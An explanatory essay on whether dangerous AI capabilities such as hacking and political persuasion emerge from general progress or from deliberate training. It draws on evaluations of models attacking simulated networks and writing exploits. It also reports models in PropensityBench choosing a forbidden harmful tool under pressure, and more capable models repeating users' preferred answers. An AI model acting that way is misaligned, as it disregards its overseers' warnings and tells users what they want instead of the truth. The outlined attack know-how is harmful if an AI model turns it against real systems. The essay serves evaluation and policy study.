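# Do dangerous AI capabilities arise inevitably from general progress, or must someone aim for them?

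## What would it mean for a dangerous capability to be inevitable?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if people used or released the system without limits. Examples include breaking into computer networks and helping someone build a biological weapon. Some of these capabilities may arise as by-products of making AI better in general, while others may arise only if somebody sets out to build them.

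Two cases show the difference between a capability that comes from general progress and one that developers aim for. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, and a news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, adds that the company did not train it on security tasks. In contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues deliberately made language models better at changing people's political views in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They collected tens of thousands of conversations in which a model argued about politics with British adults, trained a second model to predict how far each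 reply would shift a person's opinion, and used the reply with the highest prediction at every turn.

Calling either capability inevitable could mean several things, and some of them are much easier to defend than others.

### Capability, propensity, deployment and harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task that something can perform and how competently it does so in specific conditions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to get out of its own computing environment, earn money and use the money to run other AI systems. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced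 general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists fourteen capabilities that could be sources of risk, including using tools, learning new tasks and handling images and sound as well as text.

Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left many generally useful skills off their list of dangerous capabilities. If those skills were included, a few capabilities on the list would be inevitable more or less by definition, because a model that could not use tools or learn new tasks would hardly count as general. Whether narrower skills such as hacking are inevitable is an open question.

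Even a narrow skill comes in degrees, so a forecast that a dangerous capability will arrive means little unless it specifies the level that counts as dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes setting that level either where the risk becomes unacceptable or at anything beyond what attackers can already do. The second threshold rises as attackers get better tools. One name can also cover separate skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, points out that an attacker must both find a flaw and write a working exploit for it. The evidence for a jump in Mythos Preview's exploit-writing was much clearer than for a jump in its flaw-finding.

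*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures what a system tends to do, its propensity, separately from what it is able to do. The researchers gave models a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which could finish it, and warned the models against the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors while the researchers applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because the simulated tools supplied the dangerous ability, the test measured only which tool the models chose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0 percent on the measure of choosing the harmful tool under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

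The safe option keeps failing in this setup, which makes it a harsh test, and those percentages probably do not apply to ordinary use. Their finding that a model's general capability had little to do with its propensity is more useful here. Even a sound argument that hacking skill comes with general ability would not show that a willingness to attack comes with it. Evidence of ability also has to be read with the test conditions in mind. When Britain's AI Security Institute observed Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, its testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access.

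Deployment means making a model available for use, on terms that set who may use it, with which tools, and under what safeguards and monitoring. Harm depends on those terms and on conditions outside the model. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* treats risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and as depending on misuse, autonomy and access to tools. A capability could therefore be certain to exist but be available to only a few people. It could also spread to millions of people and do little damage because defenders had already fixed the weaknesses it exploits. It is one claim that a capability will exist, another that many people will have it, and a third that it will do harm, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

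### Where a developer can aim at a skill, or avoid it

Current general models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets these weights from examples. Bengio and colleagues divide the making of such a model into stages, and developers can target a particular skill much more easily at some stages than at others.

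To build a model, developers first collect text, code and images from across the internet, then clean and filter them. At this stage they can try to avoid a skill by removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge, or aim for one by adding more material on the subject.

The next stage is pretraining. A language model works through billions or trillions of examples, predicting what comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers don't specify which skills the model should acquire, and apart from choosing the data, they have hardly any way to single out one skill during pretraining. Training tends to strengthen whatever helps with prediction, such as grammar, chemistry or an understanding of how programs fail.

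Post-training gives developers many ways to aim for a capability. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an objective check, often by a program. For example, the model writes code, and the program runs it against tests and gives a reward if it passes.

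The developer decides which tasks go into this stage. A developer who wanted a hacking model could add exercises that reward crashing a target program, and one who didn't could leave them out or train the model to refuse requests for attacks. Refusal training changes what a model tends to do, though, and the ability may remain. Persuasion can't be checked automatically the way a crash can, so Hackenburg and colleagues had to get their training signal from conversations with real people.

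Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from larger models alone. Mathematics and programming, where automatic checks work well, are broad subjects, so training on them may also produce skills that nobody chose. These gains therefore may not show that developers choose what their models can do.

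Last, the developer builds a system around the model, with "scaffolding" (software that lets the model plan, run programs and act on the web) and filters that block harmful requests or answers. This stage requires no training, and users can often do it too. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, outsiders can also redo the post-training.

### Senses of "inevitable"

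Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers could train models with skills in deception, cyber offense or weapons design "without actively seeking these capabilities". A stronger claim is that a capability is inevitable as a side effect, meaning that any system with enough general ability will have it, whatever its developers intend. Hacking is the natural candidate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* argues that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. But one company's model cannot establish a claim about every system. The claim also covers only what happens if general progress continues, and leaves open whether it will.

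A capability can instead be inevitable by incentive, meaning that it takes deliberate work but the rewards are great enough that someone will do it. Political persuasion trained into a model might be an example. Hackenburg and colleagues name some of the people who would gain from it, including those who run coordinated fake accounts for money or ideology and those who want to stir up unrest in a rival country. They might need only a small open model, possibly one that runs on a laptop. This kind of inevitability depends on who wants the capability, how much money and effort they need to get it, and whether anyone can stop them. A law could change those facts, but it couldn't change which abilities come with coding skill. Showing that people have a motive also doesn't prove that any of them will act.

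"Inevitable" can also mean that a capability is certain to arrive eventually, but at an unknown date. For example, someone may be sure that AI will one day carry out AI research without human help, but have no idea when. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. Belief in eventual arrival is compatible with all of these futures. The claim is weak because nothing that happens by any given year could refute it. It also leaves out the timing, which people can act on. Anthropic gave organizations that maintain critical software early access to Mythos Preview because it expected similar capabilities to spread before long. Whether such a head start is useful depends on how long it lasts.

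A developer may train a model that turns out to be good at hacking, even though the developer never wanted that skill and had no incentive to produce it. A political operative may be unable to resist training a model to persuade, even though general training supplies only part of the persuasive effect. And someone can correctly predict that a capability is coming without knowing how or when it will arise.

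### The scale of extra work

Few capabilities will be either wholly inevitable or wholly the result of deliberate effort. Sehwag and colleagues write of dangerous capabilities that models could acquire "through continued scaling or specialized training", and it makes sense to treat those two routes as the ends of a spectrum. A capability's position depends on how much additional work someone must deliberately do to bring a model with a given level of general ability to the dangerous level of that particular skill.

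At the low end, a plain request is enough. Further along, someone has to write careful prompts or connect the model to tools. The next level is fine-tuning the model on a modest set of examples, and the one after that is collecting data that does not yet exist and running a substantial training program on it. At the far end, the capability needs engineering outside the model, such as a vehicle and sensors for the model to control.

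Whether a dangerous capability is inevitable depends on how much extra work it needs at a given level of general ability. If that work shrinks toward nothing as general ability rises, the capability is inevitable as a side effect. If the work stays substantial but someone will always be able and willing to do it, the capability is inevitable by incentive. If the work stays high and nobody would gain enough to justify it, the capability is not inevitable in either sense. Persuasion is an intermediate case, since models with no special persuasion training already shifted opinions in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and such training could add to the effect.

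Measuring *W* is harder than defining it. Evaluators rely on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or light training to get a model to show an ability it already has. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* calls on developers to match the elicitation that likely misusers could manage. This is sensible for safety, but it blurs the line between revealing a skill and adding one. If a model writes working exploits only after a week of fine-tuning, it is unclear whether it already had the skill. We can measure the extra work without settling that question, because the week of fine-tuning is the amount being measured.

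Tests can make the estimate of *W* too high or too low. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system's release, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model that fails a hacking test may be far from the skill, or the testers may have missed the right prompt, in which case their estimate is too high. The estimate can be too low if the general training already included many security exercises, because hacking will then seem to take no extra work when someone has already done that work.

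### Why the answer matters

If hacking is a side effect of coding skill, banning the development of hacking models won't prevent them, because every developer of a strong enough coding model will produce one without trying. Governments would have to regulate general ability itself, or else could only restrict who uses the resulting models. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that one way to respond to worrying test results is to train a smaller or otherwise weaker model, which means giving up useful abilities along with dangerous ones. European law already partly regulates general ability. The AI Act ties "systemic risk" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide such models.

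If a capability arises only when someone aims for it, narrow limits can work. For example, a rule against training models for covert political persuasion would not affect ordinary coding and medical models. How well the rule worked would depend on *W*, since a project that takes a large team and months of data collection is easier to notice and stop than one that takes an afternoon on a laptop.

A government that misjudges whether a dangerous capability is inevitable could ban hacking models and feel protected, while products nobody thought of as weapons become able to hack anyway. Or it could hold back general progress to prevent something a much narrower rule would have stopped.

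## Why do dangerous skills tend to rise with general ability?

The argument that dangerous skills arise as side effects of general progress depends on how much they overlap with useful skills. The overlap is large for hacking. For biological weapons, a model can learn much of the theory from ordinary science but none of the hands-on laboratory practice.

### Where useful and harmful work overlap

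Most of the work in a harmful task is ordinary. Someone breaking into a company's network has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it behaves, run a test, interpret the error message and try something else. A programmer tracking down a crash does the same things. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the knowledge a long task requires from planning the task and from execution, or carrying out the plan without mistakes. A model that gets better at planning and execution on harmless projects can use both skills on harmful ones.

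In software security, fixing a flaw and exploiting it take nearly the same work until the last step. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 64-character name but never checks how long the name is. A maintainer has to notice the missing check, work out which inputs reach it, and confirm the problem by entering a name long enough to crash the program. An attacker has to do all of that too. The maintainer then adds a length check, while the attacker crafts a name whose extra characters make the computer run the attacker's commands. That last step can take a lot of skill, so the overlap isn't complete. But a developer can hardly train a model to find flaws for defenders without giving attackers much of what they need. Defenders do want such models, and the AI Security Institute's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mentions that they have reported significant advances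 in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

Broad training data also contains hazardous knowledge. It includes papers on how viruses spread, chemistry textbooks and write-ups of old software flaws, most of which weren't written to help attackers. A virologist's explanation of why one strain spreads more easily than another helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone who wants a more dangerous virus. As a model gets better at predicting scientific text in general during pretraining, it will tend to get better at predicting the dangerous parts too, unless the developer filters them out.

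Finally, training on one set of tasks can improve performance on others. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that models can do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although nobody explicitly included those tasks in pretraining. They also describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on tasks outside the mixture. The training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the effect in smaller models of a different design, so transfer doesn't begin at a fixed size. Still, when the recipe was the same, larger models gained more from the training. If that pattern holds for dangerous skills, reaching them takes less extra work as general ability grows.

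### How steady progress can produce a sudden skill

Many dangerous tasks succeed only if every step in a long series goes right. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model's chance of finishing is then *p*¹⁰. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it finishes about 60 percent, and at 99 percent about 90 percent.

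Someone who tests only single steps sees a score rise from 80 to 95, which looks like routine progress. Someone who tests the whole task sees a model go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Sinha and colleagues turn the same arithmetic around to ask how long a task a model can manage. The length at which the chance of success falls to *s* is about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Longer tasks make the jump sharper:

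| Success per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 68 steps |

The 32-step column matches a real test. The AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later completed it in 6 of 10. Under the simple formula, the success rate doubles in this way if reliability per step rises from only about 96 to 98 percent.

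An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught doesn't need high reliability. With an 11 percent chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 69 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can therefore make a skill dangerous even when a single test run would usually fail.

Real models don't meet the assumptions behind this arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues tested execution by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. With a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have stayed above 50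 percent for almost 70 turns.

Part of the reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns, its later turns got worse, and using a larger model did not fix this. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were much less affected. In a related test that packed many steps into a single turn, GPT-5 with such reasoning executed more than 2,100 steps, against 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Models can therefore do worse than the formula predicts when mistakes lead to more mistakes, and better when they notice and correct them. Even so, larger models in the dictionary test kept going for many more turns than smaller ones with equally good first-step scores, as the arithmetic suggests.

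### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022, it seemed to be a basic fact about language models that skills appeared suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-weight version scored much higher.

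A skill that seems to need a special design may instead appear in a larger model of the same general design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance when it was scaled up to 540 billion weights.

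Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-step task, with digits in place of steps. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model earns a point only when every digit is right, its accuracy is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. A steady improvement in accuracy on each digit then looks like a jump in the score.

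Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by rescoring models' existing answers to arithmetic problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth rise. They also kept the strict scoring but used many more test problems, and found that small models scored slightly above chance, which earlier tests had too few problems to detect. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

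Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not account for why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly rose above chance, or predict the model size at which a jump would come. Later work has partly supported both sides. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks on which performance jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models not by size but by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models of different sizes performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scores.

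The model size at which a skill appears may also depend partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments that repeated the same training with different random starting points, on tasks that required models to handle longer inputs. The results clustered into a high group and a low group. A series of models could therefore show a smooth trend if they all fell in one group, or a sudden jump if a larger model fell in the high group by chance. Two developers using the same training method might then see the same skill appear at different model sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the scoring rule, test questions or prompt change, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

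For attacks, the strict score is often the relevant one. An intruder who fails at the ninth of ten steps usually doesn't get what they came for, so the jump in successful attacks is real even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful for earlier warning, because evaluators who measure each step separately may see a dangerous skill coming while the full attack still fails every time.

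### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as logic, medicine and mathematics. Using principal component analysis, they combined each model's scores into the weighted sum that varies most from one model to the next. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. They then compared it with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

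Models with more general ability had more hazardous knowledge, and the link was strong. The published correlations between general ability and test score are −87.5 percent for biology, −81.1 percent for chemistry and −86.0 percent for cybersecurity. On this scale, 100 percent means that two rankings of the models are identical, and −100 percent means that one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues wanted a higher score to mean a safer model on every benchmark, so a model lost points for each hazardous question it answered correctly. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission exams designed to measure much the same thing.

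The correlation is strong partly because of which models and tests were chosen. The models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any test would rank such different models in a similar order. The general score also draws on medical and academic exams, which resemble the hazardous biology questions in format and content. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show whether even the top model had reached a dangerous level.

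Ren and colleagues found that the more capable models they tested tended to have more hazardous knowledge but were not more resistant to misuse. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, correlated negatively with general ability, at between −28 and −43 percent. More capable chat models were also more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred.

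### One general ability, or many that improve together?

Hazardous knowledge is part of a wider pattern in which models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Psychologists have found a similar but weaker pattern in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores.

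Comparing models released over several years exaggerates how closely their skills are linked. Newer models do better at everything, so the correlations would be high even if developers had improved each skill separately. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to correct for this using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A single general factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share. That fell to 59.6 percent after Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict. The sample was too small to measure the fall precisely, or even to rule out that there was none. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models differ in their data and methods as well as their dates. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), adjusted for model size instead.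 By Zhu's account, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Both results suggest that much of the general factor remains after adjustment, though it is weaker than it appears in the raw scores.

The common factor does not explain all the variation in models' scores. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialize in models that reason at length. The later group contained only four models, and Zhu still found a dominant factor in a much larger sample from July 2026, which suggests that general ability did not split into separate abilities after that. Zhu also found that, under the statistical methods that fitted best, several factors predicted scores on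 a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a single average did. The average explained 77 percent of the variation in scores on tests of paid professional work, and the extra factors raised this to 81 percent. Ho and colleagues similarly concluded in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that one score per model predicts most results well but misses some specialization.

The correlations don't show why the factor exists, because two different explanations would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes both. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all.

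Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component of the scores. Models that scored high on this component were good at computer-use tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for the contingent world, since they would have less reason to buy it in a purely deep world. A direct test would measure performance on an unusual task that no model had trained on, but outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual.

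Dangerous skills could be side effects of general progress even if training on one task improves only similar tasks. Developers would still produce a harmful skill when it is close to one that customers pay for. Hacking is close to coding, and hazardous biology is close to the biology that drug companies want help with. A harmful skill far from anything profitable would need its own training, unless training also improves very different tasks.

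### From answering questions to carrying out attacks

A multiple-choice score shows that a model can recognize a correct answer on a list. Carrying out an attack also requires choosing a goal, working out the steps without a list of options, and recovering when something fails. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble recovering from basic errors in long workflows. Anyone who reads Ren and colleagues' correlations as a measure of attack ability is assuming that these practical skills rise with knowledge.

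Practical tests in cybersecurity support that assumption. AISI asks models to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and rates each task by how long it would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software engineering, using results from METR, a nonprofit research group. We would expect such similar rates if hacking skill comes from coding skill, but also if developers had trained for both at once. The match therefore supports a link between the two skills but doesn't show which, if either, leads to the other.

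There is much less evidence of this practical kind in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would do so.

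## Did AI hacking skill come from general coding progress or from training for it?

Anthropic's explanation of how Mythos Preview learned to hack is the clearest example of the side-effect claim. In the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

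Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code on web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also run each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and grade the worst crash it causes on a five-level scale. At the fifth level, the model takes control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten programs.

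Users needed little effort or expertise to get these results. The researchers essentially asked the model to find a security flaw in a program. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training made a similar request in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But a model may respond well to a plain request because its developer has already trained it on thousands of similar tasks, so this ease of use doesn't rule out training for hacking.

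The word "explicitly" also allows for indirect training. Ordinary training on programming tasks can include fixing security flaws, and pretraining data contains many write-ups of old ones. A developer could truthfully report that nobody had trained a model to attack software, even though its training had covered much of what an attacker needs to know. Anthropic's statement deserves weight because the company knows what was in the training, but outsiders can't check it.

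### The case for targeted training

An AI researcher outside Anthropic proposed a different explanation in April 2026, but called it highly speculative and said they had no inside information. The researcher suggested that Mythos Preview was probably the first Claude model that Anthropic had seriously trained to carry out and defend against cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

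Attacks suit that method well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and a huge amount of open-source software is available to practice on. Anthropic had already built the isolated test environments in which its models practice programming. It also regularly tested their hacking ability for safety reasons, and its engineers could have turned those tests into training exercises without much trouble.

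Anthropic's own methods confirm that it is easy to check whether a flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool reliably distinguishes real ones from imagined ones. They used Opus 4.6 to look for such flaws in Firefox and sent the browser's developers 112 reports, all of which were correct.

Anthropic could therefore have trained for hacking cheaply, and the pattern of Mythos Preview's gains is evidence that it did. Larger pretraining runs usually improve a model modestly across many subjects, whereas a sudden rise in one skill usually follows training on that skill, as happened with competition mathematics and programming in 2025. Mythos Preview improved most in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering, and less in most other areas.

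This argument has some force, but the tests it compares are not on the same scale. A model that already solves most problems on a coding test has little room to improve, while one that almost always fails at writing exploits can improve tenfold. Exploits are also all-or-nothing tasks, so a steady gain in reliability can look like a jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which gave models two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157. If every exploit took ten equally hard and independent steps, the success rate per step would have to rise from about 66 to 84 percent to produce that increase. That would still be a lot of progress for two months, but less startling than a tenfold gain.

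Tests that give partial credit also make the jump look less abrupt. ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into 16 automatically checked stages. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the flaws, and Opus 4.6 and later models made some progress on the middle stages. Only Mythos Preview regularly got through the later ones. It gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so on any of them with the same test software.

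The AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar in its 32-step simulated attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Opus 4.6 never finished the whole attack, while Mythos Preview finished it 3 times in 10. A spike in a score that counts only complete attacks is therefore weak evidence of special training, because general progress can produce one too.

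### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into a single index. It then compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

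An advance of 7 months is large in a field that moves this fast, but the existing trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026. That trend was steep. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI put the doubling time for hacking tasks at 4.7 months, replacing its estimate of 8 months from only three months earlier. Epoch AI's index can't show what caused the jump, because a model may be ahead of trend in hacking just because it is ahead of trend in programming. A fairer way to argue from uneven gains would be to compare how many months ahead of trend the same model was in each subject.

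It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money on them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

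Models therefore seem to have gradually become good at finding flaws, across several developers and model sizes, as one would expect of a side effect of general coding progress. The dispute over special training is mostly about writing exploits.

### Similar jumps at a second developer

If hacking skill follows from general progress, other developers should get it at about the same level of general ability. GPT-5.5 seemed to confirm this within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, and that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. gentic.news adds that AISI regards hacking skill as emerging from general gains in AI. But AISI's tests measure what a finished model can do, not how the developer trained it.

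The AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran harder tests. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network that follows many standard defensive practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the December 2026 results.

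| Simulated target | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small, weakly defended company network (32 steps) | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| Same network | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| Same network | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
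| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

All these tests were easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The ranges AISI used in April had no defenders responding to the intrusion and no penalty for setting off alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that in the Zero Energy test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions.

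AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path that the designers had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model that had only learned the standard tricks of hacking exercises would probably have struggled there. The behavior looks like a general ability to investigate unfamiliar systems, though training on enough varied attacks might also produce it.

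### OpenAI before and after it trained for security

OpenAI's success is weaker evidence for the side-effect claim because the company trained its models for security work. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described this coding model as the first OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". GPT-5.5 and the Astra models came later, so their jumps could reflect better general ability, more security training, or both.

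OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that three coding models, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, had each brought a large jump in performance on professional "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI attributed the gains to general improvements that "translate to capability jumps" in specialized fields such as cybersecurity. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model trained directly to find vulnerabilities, all three earlier jumps happened without that training.

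This is probably the best public evidence that hacking skill can rise as a side effect of work on coding. OpenAI was announcing that it had begun security training, so it had no obvious reason to hide earlier training of the same kind. But its statement is only about finding vulnerabilities, and the earlier models may have been trained on other security tasks.

OpenAI's results also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, the score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 67.4 to 77.6 percent, while the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, barely changed, from 56.4 to 56.8 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex also improved from 64.0 to 77.3 percent on command-line tasks and from 38.2 to 64.7 percent on using ordinary desktop software. Those practical skills help with hacking, so the capture-the-flag gain may come partly from them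 and not only from security training.

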